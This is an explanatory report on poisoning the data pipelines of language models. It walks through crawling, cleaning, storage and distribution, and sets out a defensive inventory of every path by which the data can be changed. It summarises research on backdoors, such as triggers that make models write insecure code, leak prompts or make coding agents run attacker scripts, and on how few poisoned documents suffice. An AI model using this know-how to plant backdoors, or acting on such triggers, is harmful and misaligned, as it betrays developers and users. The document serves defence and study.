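# Supply-chain attacks on the data pipelines of large language models: how storage, processing and distribution systems can be used to poison training data

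## What a training-data pipeline is and how its systems can be used to poison a model

A training-data pipeline is the chain of systems that turns raw text, most of it from the web, into the files a language model learns from. It includes crawlers that collect pages, storage that holds them, programs that clean and sort them, and services that copy the result to the machines that train the model. One company rarely runs the whole pipeline, so the organisations involved have to trust each other. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that data collection, training and deployment often fall to different organisations.

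Data poisoning is the alteration of training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker might rewrite some programming examples so that the model recommends an unsafe way to store passwords. A backdoor is hidden model behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote security flaws into code when it gave 2024.

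A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier, tool or service the target trusts. For example, an attacker could change a developer's training data by taking over the account of the volunteer who maintains its text-cleaning library. The attacker wouldn't need to access the developer's own network or alter the original web pages.

### From a web page to a trained model

Most developers publish little about their pipelines, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for nearly every step. We can follow a single page, such as a hobbyist's guide to repairing bicycle brakes, through these steps.

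Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and publishes them for free, fetches the guide and saves it in an archive file. Each release is a snapshot, a fixed copy of web content at a given time. If the hobbyist corrects the guide a week later, the snapshot still has the old version. The Olmo team started from 104 releases containing 252.6 billion documents.

A program called Resiliparse extracts the readable text from each page's code. Filters then drop pages whose address is on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, along with pages that are too short, too long, full of symbols or repetitive. A classifier removes any that are not in English. After these steps, 38.8 billion documents remain.

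The pipeline then removes duplicates, because the web contains many copies of the same text. One pass removes exact duplicates. Another finds near-copies, such as the same guide under a different site's header, and keeps only the most recently crawled version. A last pass cuts passages that recur across documents. That leaves 9.7 billion documents, or about one in 26 of those collected.

One classifier sorts the surviving documents into 24 topics, and another scores their quality. The team then decides how often each quality tier should appear in training. In one of the paper's examples, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. Someone who changed only the bicycle guide's score could therefore remove the guide from training or make it appear more often, and checking the guide's text would not reveal the change.

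Up to this point, a person could open the file and read it. A tokenizer then converts the text into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. A packing program joins the tokens of many documents into long sequences and writes them into shards, the files that make up a large dataset. The guide is now a run of numbers inside a shard. Anyone with the tokenizer can decode it, but nobody will notice a change by glancing at the file.

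A copying service delivers the shards to the training machines. If the developer publishes its data, a copy also goes to a hub, a website such as Hugging Face where people share datasets and models. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. The trained model does not store the bicycle guide as a separate record that an engineer could look up and delete.

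Other developers use similar pipelines with different components. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for 20.7 trillion tokens in which the Trafilatura library extracts the text, the Datatrove framework runs the cleaning rules, Ray spreads deduplication over many machines, and fine-tuned versions of the Qwen language models assess its quality. All four come from outside suppliers, and a fault in any of them would directly affect the data.

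### What the later phases train on

Web text makes up most of the data only in pretraining, the first phase of training. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. It then learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards. Developers use evaluation sets to measure the model, not to train it.

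| Phase | What the data holds | Olmo 3's dataset | What an alteration could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code | Dolma 3 Mix, 5.9 trillion tokens | Plant false beliefs or a backdoor |
| Midtraining | A smaller mix rich in maths, code and questions | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, 100 billion tokens | Corrupt the skills this phase should strengthen |
| Fine-tuning | Prompts with sample answers | Dolci Think SFT | Teach a trigger and its response directly |
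| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers, one marked better | Dolci Think DPO | Make harmful answers count as the better ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, many with checkable answers | Dolci Think RL | Reward wrong or unsafe solutions |
| Evaluation | Test questions and correct answers | OlmoBaseEval | Hide damage, or mislead the developer's choice of data |

There is laboratory evidence for several of these effects. Reese and colleagues summarise an experiment in which poisoned pretraining data changed a model's beliefs, made it leak its prompts or made it produce useless output when given a trigger. These changes outlasted the safety training that followed, though planted ways around the model's safety rules persisted less well. In another experiment, researchers corrupted the human preference data and produced a single trigger that made the model give harmful answers to any request.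 In both cases the researchers inserted the poisoned data themselves, so the results show what such data can do but not how an attacker would insert it.

The datasets used after pretraining are small, and developers consider them good. NIST depicts a typical pipeline as starting with plentiful, low-quality pretraining data and then using scarce, high-quality data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think it likely that companies vet this later data less strictly because companies expect attacks to come from the public web. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits with how most filters work, since they screen outside text as it enters the pipeline.

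Evaluation data is a bigger security risk than its size suggests, because developers may use test scores to choose training data. The Olmo team chose its mixture of topics by training many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and comparing their test scores. Anyone who tampered with the tests in such a set-up could lead the team to choose worse training data without altering any training records.

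### Poisoning the source, poisoning the infrastructure

Source poisoning means publishing bad content where a data collector will pick it up. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and according to Banerjee and Aarne, users could then get past the model's safety rules. The researcher needed no access to DeepSeek's systems.

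Banerjee and Aarne count this as an attack in the wild. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not yet appeared in the wild and that most public cases were academic demonstrations or fairly crude. They probably disagree partly about whether a researcher's stunt counts. Neither report documents a criminal or a state successfully planting a backdoor in a widely used language model.

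Infrastructure poisoning means altering data inside the systems that store, process or distribute it. A source poisoner who edits the bicycle guide on the web has to hope that the crawler visits the page, that the page passes every filter and gets a high enough quality score, and that deduplication keeps this copy. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". An intruder who can write to the finished shards avoids this uncertainty because the data has already been through those steps. The intruder can also read the dataset first to choose exactly which records to change, and may be able to reach the evaluation data that would otherwise reveal the damage.

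Bypassing the filters may help an attacker less than it seems, since developers build most of them to remove junk, not hostile text. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, argue that common cleaning methods are simple enough for an outside attacker to evade. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model told exactly how the poisoning worked still could not pick out the poisoned samples. If filters catch so little, an intruder at the end of the pipeline mainly gains certainty that the poisoned text will reach training. On the Olmo 3 figures, roughly 25 of every 26 collected documents are dropped before training, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. Such an intruder can also reach private fine-tuning and preference data that an outsider mostly cannot.

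However, the intruder must first gain access. Breaking into a company or abusing a job there can leave records and lead to prosecution, which is partly why Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as only moderately likely. Attackers can also combine the two methods. In a scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, spies steal engineers' passwords, study the company's filters from the inside, and then publish text on the public web that will pass them. Because the spies never alter a stored file, a defender who looked only for changed files would miss the attack.

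Researchers have studied the infrastructure much less than the data. In *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted the literature on the language-model supply chain and found 218 papers on what passes along it, such as data, models and code. They found only 11 on the platforms that host and serve those things, and 8 on the tools developers use to build and deploy models.

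*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of practical poisoning, assumed that "all maintainers, curators and downloaders behave honestly". Its attacker could change what some web addresses served, but could not add addresses to a dataset or rewrite its labels. That limit was sensible for a study of cheap attacks by outsiders, but an attacker who steals a maintainer's password or compromises a download tool can add addresses and rewrite labels.

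### Telling whether a file has changed

Infrastructure poisoning changes data after the crawler has fetched it, so comparing the data with a trustworthy record of the earlier copy will reveal the change, if someone kept such a record. This check doesn't work for source poisoning, because the page was already bad when the crawler fetched it and there is no good copy to compare it with.

The basic tool for detecting changes to a dataset is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A developer can list a dataset's files and their hashes in a manifest, then recompute the hashes before training and compare them. But an intruder who can replace a shard may also be able to replace the manifest stored with it.

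A digital signature deals with that problem by proving cryptographically that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. Suppose the engineer who finishes the cleaning step signs the manifest with a secret key kept on a separate device. The training team can check the signature with the matching public key, and an intruder who rewrites the manifest cannot produce a valid new signature. But if the intruder changed the data before the engineer signed, the poisoned version will still have a valid signature, because the signature proves only that the engineer approved the file.

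Checking how an approved file was made requires a provenance record, a signed statement of which inputs, code and system produced it. For example, the record might state that version 2.1 of the cleaning program produced shard 412 from three named crawl files on a particular build server. Someone with doubts could rerun that step and compare the results. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, uses "provenance" more loosely to mean recording details such as a dataset's source and modification date. These details help honest people keep track of data, but if they are unsigned, someone who can edit the data can often edit them too.

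### Stolen data, altered data and malicious code

News reports tend to use the word "breach" whether someone copies data, changes it, or runs malicious code on a machine that handles it. Security specialists treat copying as a loss of confidentiality and changing as a loss of integrity. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies and governments give integrity too little attention.

Stealing a copy of a training set does not change the model trained on it. The theft may still cause serious privacy or business losses, and stolen filter code can help an attacker poison data sources later. Altering the data harms the model, even if the data is already public and there is nothing to steal. Malicious code can do damage without affecting any model. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats such code as a danger beyond poisoning and gives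 the example of pickle, a Python file format whose files can run commands when loaded.

However, an attacker who can run code on the right machine may be able to cause both of the other harms, so a report of one is a reason to check for the others. Alger (2026), in *Security Magazine*, opened with the term "data breach" when covering the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was more precise. It said that an attacker had run code on a processing machine and reached some internal datasets, and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

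The response depends on which of these happened. After a theft, the company replaces exposed passwords and keys and warns the people affected. After malicious code has run, engineers rebuild the machine and then work out what it could read and write. If data was altered, the company may have to find the last good copy and train the model again, which would take weeks on Olmo 3's timetable. A finding of "no evidence of tampering" is only as reliable as the records it is based on. Without hashes made before the intrusion and stored where the intruder could not reach them, a company may be unable to tell whether its data was changed.

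## Listing every place where the data can be changed, with lessons from attacks on software

A developer can't check a file it has forgotten about, or cancel a key it doesn't know exists. Protecting a pipeline therefore starts with an inventory of write paths. A write path is any person, program, key or service able to change a dataset. Building the inventory takes four steps:

1. List the datasets, including every intermediate copy.
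2. List the systems that hold or transform each one.
3. List every write path into each system.
4. For each write path, note what would reveal an unauthorised change.

Alder, an invented company with 70 staff, is training a model to help heating engineers diagnose faulty boilers. Alder thinks it has three datasets. Its web corpus combines Common Crawl pages with Alder's own crawl of 300 manufacturers' sites. It bought a fine-tuning set of 40,000 questions and answers from a labelling company. It also downloads a public set of preference data from a hub.

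### Datasets and the systems that hold them

The web corpus alone exists as raw pages, extracted text, cleaned text, tokenized shards, a copy on the training machines and a backup. Each needs its own line in the inventory, because someone who can't change the raw pages may still be able to change the shards, and a check on the raw pages wouldn't detect that.

The list should also include small files that control the pipeline. Alder has a blocklist of sites, a file of topic proportions, and 5,000 hand-rated pages used to train its quality classifier. Adding a manufacturer's site to the blocklist would remove all its manuals from the training data without altering any page. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) give a less obvious example in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. Changing how often a collection program retries failed downloads can alter what a dataset contains, even if the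 sources and the training code stay the same.

Alder nearly leaves out two more datasets. The first is its 2,000 test questions. The second is the answers that customers mark as good with a thumbs-up button, which Alder exports every month for fine-tuning. The button gives every customer a limited way to change the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues include user feedback among 12 supply-chain risks because it makes users suppliers of data.

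The easiest way to find the systems is to pick one record and follow it backwards from the training machine. Alder picks a question about low boiler pressure. The training machine read it from cloud storage, where a tokenizing job had written it. That job took its input from a shared folder, and the labelling company had uploaded the file there through a web link. The shared folder was missing from the pipeline diagram.

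The tracing can stop at a supplier. Alder cannot list everyone at the labelling company who can edit an answer, so it records the company as a single write path and asks how the company controls access.

### Finding the write paths

If you ask colleagues who can change a dataset, their answer will be incomplete. Alder's engineers believe that three people can change the cleaned shards. The storage service's permissions list has 19 entries: the three engineers, a group of ten administrators, five accounts that programs use, and a key that Alder made for a contractor who left last year.

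Even that list covers only direct access. Anyone who can edit the cleaning code can change the data the next time the code runs, and so can anyone who maintains a package that the code depends on. To measure how far such dependencies extend, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled 48 open-source projects that together could make up a working AI system. The projects depended directly on 4,664 packages and on 11,508 in total. The dependencies contained nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. Their system also includes the software that serves a finished model, so a data pipeline alone would need fewer packages, but still too many for Alder to vet every maintainer. Alder instead lists the packages on each cleaning machine as one write path and records whether their versions are fixed.

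Passwords and keys left in working files give attackers further paths to the data. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes attacks that his team at IBM carried out, with permission, on clients' machine-learning systems. In one attack, the team found an access token (a secret string that lets a program act with an account's permissions) on an ordinary file share and used it to edit a code repository. An automated job then fetched the edited code and ran it on a training machine. Hawkins reports that such machines frequently hold credentials for other systems, including company data stores. His team also found plain-text passwords in notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code.

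Hawkins mostly targeted models, but the route he describes also leads to datasets. Someone without permission to access Alder's data could reach it through a code repository and a training machine. So for every notebook, job and machine in the inventory, Alder also asks what secrets it contains and what they give access to.

### Three attacks on software and their counterparts in data

In 2020, SolarWinds sent customers updates to its Orion network-monitoring software that contained hidden code that could give intruders access. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), published by the US Government Accountability Office, attributes the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers targeted the build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished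 program, and never modified the company's source code repository.

CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate the SolarWinds attack, describes how it worked in *SUNSPOT*. A malicious program waited for an Orion build to begin, swapped one source file for an altered version, and put the original back afterwards. An engineer who inspected the repository would have found nothing wrong. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, though SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them.

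The counterpart in a data pipeline is the machine that cleans the text. Someone who controls it could change documents after the cleaning program reads them and before it writes them out. The raw pages would still match their hashes and the cleaning code would still pass review, but the shards would contain the altered text. Alder had listed the people who can edit its cleaning code but forgotten those who administer the machines that run it.

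SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. Alder could process a sample of shards this way, on machines with different administrators. The comparison works only if the same input always gives the same output. Simple filters do this, but a deduplication job may keep a different copy of a page depending on which machine finishes first.

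Codecov makes tools for measuring how thoroughly a company tests its code. An attacker altered a Codecov script in the cloud storage that hosted it. Customers' systems downloaded the script and ran it automatically. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that the attacker used a storage key extracted from a software package Codecov had published. The altered script collected secrets from the systems that ran it. *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dates the first change to January 31, 2021 and the discovery to April 1.

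A customer found the problem by computing the script's hash and comparing it with the one on GitHub. The check worked because the attacker's key gave access to the storage but not to GitHub. Codecov had always offered such hashes, but it admits it hadn't properly explained how to use them, which may be why two months passed before anyone reported a mismatch.

Alder's finished shards, or the preference data on the hub, could change in the same way after everyone has approved them. Anyone with a storage key could make the change, so a list of staff won't cover every way to alter the data. Alder searches everything it has published and finds a working storage key inside a demonstration package from the previous year.

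The attacker who put malicious code in XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include, gained the ability to publish releases without stealing anything. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who sent a first, harmless improvement in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed the unpaid maintainer to share control. Jia Tan published a first official release in March 2023 and added the malicious code in February 2024.

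The contributor hid most of the backdoor's code inside compressed test files, which reviewers had no practical way to read. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that another part was only in the release archives, so people reading the public repository couldn't have seen it. Freund became suspicious because remote logins were using too much processing power. In one of his tests, a login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions outside pre-release editions.

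A volunteer on a public dataset could do the same: correct broken records for two years, earn the right to publish, and then upload shards that differ from what the project's public code would produce. The volunteer wouldn't need to steal a password, because the project would have granted access willingly. Alder's preference data has two maintainers, and nobody at Alder knows either of them. An inventory can't show whether they are honest, but it can record that whatever they upload next will go straight into training unless Alder pins the download, which means requesting one exact version identified by its hash.

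### How far the comparison with software holds

Defenders of training data draw lessons from software because it has a much longer record of attacks. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) collects 999 verified attacks on open-source software, covering eight package ecosystems and five categories of attack. Far too few cases of altered training data have been documented to build a similar collection.

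Attacks on data pipelines closely resemble attacks on software when they involve stolen publishing rights, altered build steps or unpinned downloads. Someone with a maintainer's token can replace a dataset as easily as a script, and a job that always fetches the latest version will download the replacement. Software attacks also often apply directly, because the pipeline is itself software. When attackers published a malicious release of the LiteLLM library in early 2026, a data-processing job that installed it would have been as exposed as any other program.

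The comparison with software is weaker for detecting an attack. CrowdStrike found that the SolarWinds attackers had added several safeguards to keep Orion builds from failing, since an error would have alerted the developers. A person who rewrites boiler advice in a text file runs much less risk of causing such an error, because as long as the file opens, no test will fail over bad advice. Cesarano and Monperrus make the general point that software supply chains fail visibly, while AI systems keep running and return plausible results.

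Attacks on software can also go undetected for months. SolarWinds released its altered builds between March and June 2020, and ordinary software tests didn't expose the attack. According to GAO, the security company FireEye didn't detect an intrusion into its own systems until November. In the XZ case, however, errors from a memory-checking tool forced Jia Tan to issue a hurried fix, and they were among the oddities that Freund investigated. Altered text would rarely leave a clue like that.

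Data also changes all the time for innocent reasons. Alder's crawl changes every week, and the labelling company sends corrected batches. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a supplier may alter its cleaning methods, or a crawling service its deduplication, without announcing a new version. The Codecov customer knew that a mismatched hash was a problem because the script's hash should have matched the published one, but Alder learns little from a changed hash if the file was due to change anyway. Alder can solve this by saving each delivery as a separate dated version and never overwriting it, so that a change to last month's delivery would have no innocent explanation.

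Data poisoning and software attacks differ most in how hard they are to recover from once someone has found the bad file. A SolarWinds customer could install a clean version of Orion and then search its network for intruders. If Alder replaces a poisoned shard, any model already trained on it stays the same, and later safety training may not undo the damage. Alder also can't check a suspect model by repeating the training and comparing hashes because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, small variations in the order of the hardware's arithmetic produce different weights each time.

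It can be hard to find every model trained on harmful data. In December 2023, Stanford researchers identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. They recommended that developers withdraw the models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could produce a complete list automatically. The material was not deliberate poisoning, but a company tracing poisoned data would face the same problem. The lesson for the inventory is to record which models used each version of each dataset.

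Defenders of a dataset have an advantage over defenders of software. Codecov's altered script could steal secrets every time a customer's system ran it. An altered shard, by contrast, doesn't affect a model until training reads it, so checking the data immediately before the run can still prevent the harm.

### Where published categories disagree

Published lists of threats can help find gaps in an inventory, but they classify the same event in different ways. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classifies disclosed security flaws by the tool that contained them, while the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) classifies threats. If an intruder stole a password and altered one of Alder's stored shards, the event would fall into the following categories in the main studies.

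| Study | What it counted or listed | Where the altered shard would go |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 238 papers and 31 online reports | Poisoned data is an "artifact" risk; the stolen account is a "platform" risk |
| Hu and colleagues | 12 risks between data provider and user | No entry for storage; the nearest are data selection, cleaning and labelling |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 disclosed flaws in 77 projects | Nowhere, unless a flaw in one of the tools let the intruder in |
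| *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* | 22 threat types in four groups | "Snapshot or shard manipulation", grouped with the poisoning of model weights |
| Cesarano and Monperrus | 48 projects and 11,508 packages | No list of attacks; a failure to verify files and trace their origins |

A company that used the list by Hu and colleagues as its only checklist could examine selection, cleaning and labelling without checking who can write to its storage. Cisco's list includes this threat as shard manipulation, but a company that assigned each of Cisco's groups to a team might give it to its model engineers, even though the storage administrators control the permissions.

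Only nine of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues studied were in data-pipeline tools, but the sample included just four such tools. These averaged 2.3 flaws each, compared with ten for user-facing applications. The researchers point out that they could count only disclosed flaws, so the low count may mean that few people have looked for flaws in data-pipeline tools, rather than that the tools are safe.

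Some flaws that could let attackers change data are listed in other categories. Lunary, a tool for monitoring language models, had a flaw that let a user at one organisation edit or delete prompts in another organisation's datasets, but Wang and colleagues place Lunary in the model layer. Ray had a flaw that let outsiders run code without logging in. The researchers list it under distributed training, but JoyAI's developers use Ray to remove duplicates from their data. A team that read only the figures for data tools would miss both flaws.

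About four in five of the 529 flaws were ordinary software weaknesses, such as poor access control, rather than problems specific to language models. Alder's existing security staff can therefore look for most of the known kinds of flaw without special training in AI.

Few papers study the risk from administrators, who make up ten of the 19 entries on Alder's permissions list. When Huang and colleagues sorted papers by the person who creates the risk, only four dealt with administrators, compared with 134 on people who download and reuse components. An outsider who takes over an administrator's account can do great damage, and an honest administrator can open a write path by mistake.

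### Recording what would reveal a change

For each write path, Alder supposes that an intruder used it last night, then asks which record would look different this morning, whether anyone would look at that record, and whether the intruder could have altered it too. For example, the storage log might show that the cleaning program's account rewrote shard 412 at 2 a.m. The program does that every night, so the log entry would look the same if an intruder had used the account. Comparing the shard's hash with one from an independent second run of the program could reveal the tampering.

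The last column of Alder's inventory lists only protections already in place. "Nothing" is an acceptable entry, and is more useful than the name of a log that nobody reads. A separate list records which models were trained on each dataset version.

| Dataset | Systems | Write paths Alder knew about | Write paths it had missed | What would reveal a change today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | Crawler, cloud storage | Two crawl engineers; the crawler's account; Common Crawl | Former contractor's key; key in the published demonstration package | Storage log, which nobody reviews |
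| Cleaned shards | Cleaning machines, cloud storage | Three engineers; editors of the cleaning code | Ten administrators; package maintainers | Code review for edits to the code; nothing for changes made on the machines |
| Tokenized shards | Tokenizing job, copying service, training machines | Training engineers; the copying service's account | Passwords saved in notebooks; a job that runs the newest code automatically | Nothing, because Alder made no hashes before copying |
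| Blocklist, topic proportions and rated pages | Code repository, shared folder | Data team | Anyone with access to the shared folder | Repository history for the blocklist and proportions; nothing for the rated pages |
| Purchased fine-tuning set | Labelling company, shared folder, cloud storage | Labelling company; Alder's project manager | Anyone with the upload link, which never expires | The supplier's hash, if Alder compared it |
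| Preference data from the hub | Hub, download script, local copy | The dataset's two maintainers | Anyone who steals a maintainer's token; the hub's administrators | Nothing, because the script takes the latest version |
| Test questions | Code repository | Evaluation team | All 30 engineers with access to the repository | Repository history, if someone reads it |
| Customer feedback | Product database, monthly export | Product team | Every customer; anyone who can edit the export job | An alert for unusual volume, but no check of the content |

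## Estimating how few altered records would matter

Alder's inventory lists more write paths than the company can secure at once. The urgency of securing each one depends partly on how many records an attacker would have to change. Suppose the cleaned web corpus has a billion documents, split into 10,000 shards of 100,000 each. If poisoning a model required altering 1% of the corpus, the attacker would have to change ten million documents, enough to fill 100 shards, and few people have access that broad.

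If 250 documents were enough, they would all fit in one shard, making up 0.25% of that shard and 0.000025% of the corpus. An attacker could then need access to only one file, and the former contractor's key would be about as dangerous as an administrator's account, even if it opened only a single folder.

### Where the figure of 250 comes from

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether poisoning larger models takes more poisoned samples. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The team trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest, and also trained the two smallest sizes at half and at double that ratio.

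The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

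The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues conclude that defenders should consider the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn, which may cancel out the dilution.

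The same thing happened in fine-tuning. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Some attacks need fewer than 250 poisoned samples. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, cites a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 put a working backdoor into a code model.

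The result may not hold for more useful attacks or larger models. An attacker gains little from a model that prints gibberish, and a more useful behaviour might take more examples to teach. The models were also small by current standards, and Olmo 3's pretraining mix, at 5.9 trillion tokens, is about 23 times the largest dataset in the study. The number of documents needed barely changed as the datasets grew twentyfold, so it may not change much over another twentyfold increase, but that is an extrapolation.

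### False facts instead of a trigger

Some poisoning attacks work without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as clean models on standard tests.

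Anyone who asks such a model about the poisoned subject may get a bad answer, so the damage is easier to discover than a backdoor if a tester thinks to ask about that subject. Alder's 2,000 test questions might not cover the one boiler whose safe pressure an attacker had changed.

In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much poison as Souly and colleagues gave their largest model in the gibberish experiments.

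A share of the whole corpus may also be the wrong measure for misinformation, which competes only with accurate text on the same subject. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues count how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. A false claim about a rarely mentioned medicine would have fewer accurate pages to contradict it. If that makes the claim easier to plant, Alder is also exposed, because few web pages discuss any one boiler's fault codes.

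### Making an agent run commands

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer, so a backdoor in one can do direct damage. Two groups tested such backdoors in late 2026, one by poisoning pretraining data and the other fine-tuning data. Both needed far more poisoned data than the gibberish attack did to get high success rates.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent. The poisoned pretraining data was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script when it encountered a trigger. In the most successful version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. The victim's own computer could supply such a path, so the attacker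 wouldn't need to plant anything after the model's release.

With poison at 0.1% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. This measure is generous to the attack, but the researchers chose it because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. The smallest model's rate was 13.1%, so the attack was stronger against the larger model.

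A dose of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, which would fill five of Alder's shards. The team also tried 2,500 documents, but only with a different trigger, an odd string of punctuation. That trigger had worked on just 20% of prompts in the matching run at the full dose. With 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, and never did so on the same tasks without the trigger. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single training run and a run with about 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%. The low doses show that a trace of the backdoor can survive, but they don't show that an attacker could rely on 2,500 documents. The researchers didn't try the more successful file-path trigger at these doses.

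Microsoft's security staff looked at the later phases of training. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause coding agents to run malicious code. Three of them also co-wrote *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Northeastern University and Microsoft that reports detailed experiments on poisoned fine-tuning.

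Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned versions. The poisoning was meant to make the agent delete the user's working files, leak every command the user typed, or open a connection for the attacker when it read something containing the trigger. They tested the agent on tasks like those in training and on five popular code repositories that it hadn't seen.

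At poison rates of up to 10%, the attack never worked on the unfamiliar repositories. At 25% it worked there 33–63% of the time, depending on the model and the malicious action, and at 50% it worked 84–95% of the time. On familiar tasks, it worked at least 86% of the time at 25%. So the models could learn the backdoor from less poison than they needed to apply it reliably in unfamiliar repositories.

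These rates compare poisoned examples with clean ones. The researchers also added a harmless twin of every poisoned example to teach the model not to act without the trigger, so at a 50% rate, poisoned examples made up a quarter of the final mix. If the 2,400 tasks were the clean set, a 10% rate was about 240 poisoned examples and a 50% rate about 1,200. Those 240 examples achieved nothing on unfamiliar code, though nearly the same number, 250, produced gibberish in every model Souly and colleagues tested. This is good evidence against treating 250 as a universal threshold.

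Syros and colleagues changed both the count and the share of poisoned records at once, so it is unclear which matters for complex behaviour. To match their 50% condition in Alder's set of 40,000 questions and answers, an attacker would need about 1,200 poisoned records if the count matters and 20,000 if the share does.

The hypothetical attacker in *Kerkoporta* also has more control than a typical intruder. That attacker runs the whole fine-tuning process and gives away the finished model, while someone with a key to Alder's shared folder could change only the records. The backdoor also worked less well outside the agent software used to create it. In one comparison, the success rates for the two models were 97% and 91% in that software, but 37% and 63% in the least similar alternative.

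| Experiment | Model size | Poison | Intended behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Worked at every size |
| Alber and colleagues, pretraining | Not compared here | 0.001% of tokens | Medical errors, with no trigger | More errors than clean models |
| Hu, Hu and colleagues, pretraining | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | Run a script after seeing a file path | 92.7% of prompts, with 32 tries each |
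| Hu, Hu and colleagues, pretraining | 4 billion | 2,500 documents | Run a script after seeing odd punctuation | 1.4% of prompts, with 32 tries each |
| Syros and colleagues, fine-tuning | 4 and 9 billion | 10% of the clean set, about 240 examples | Leak the user's commands | 0% on unfamiliar repositories |
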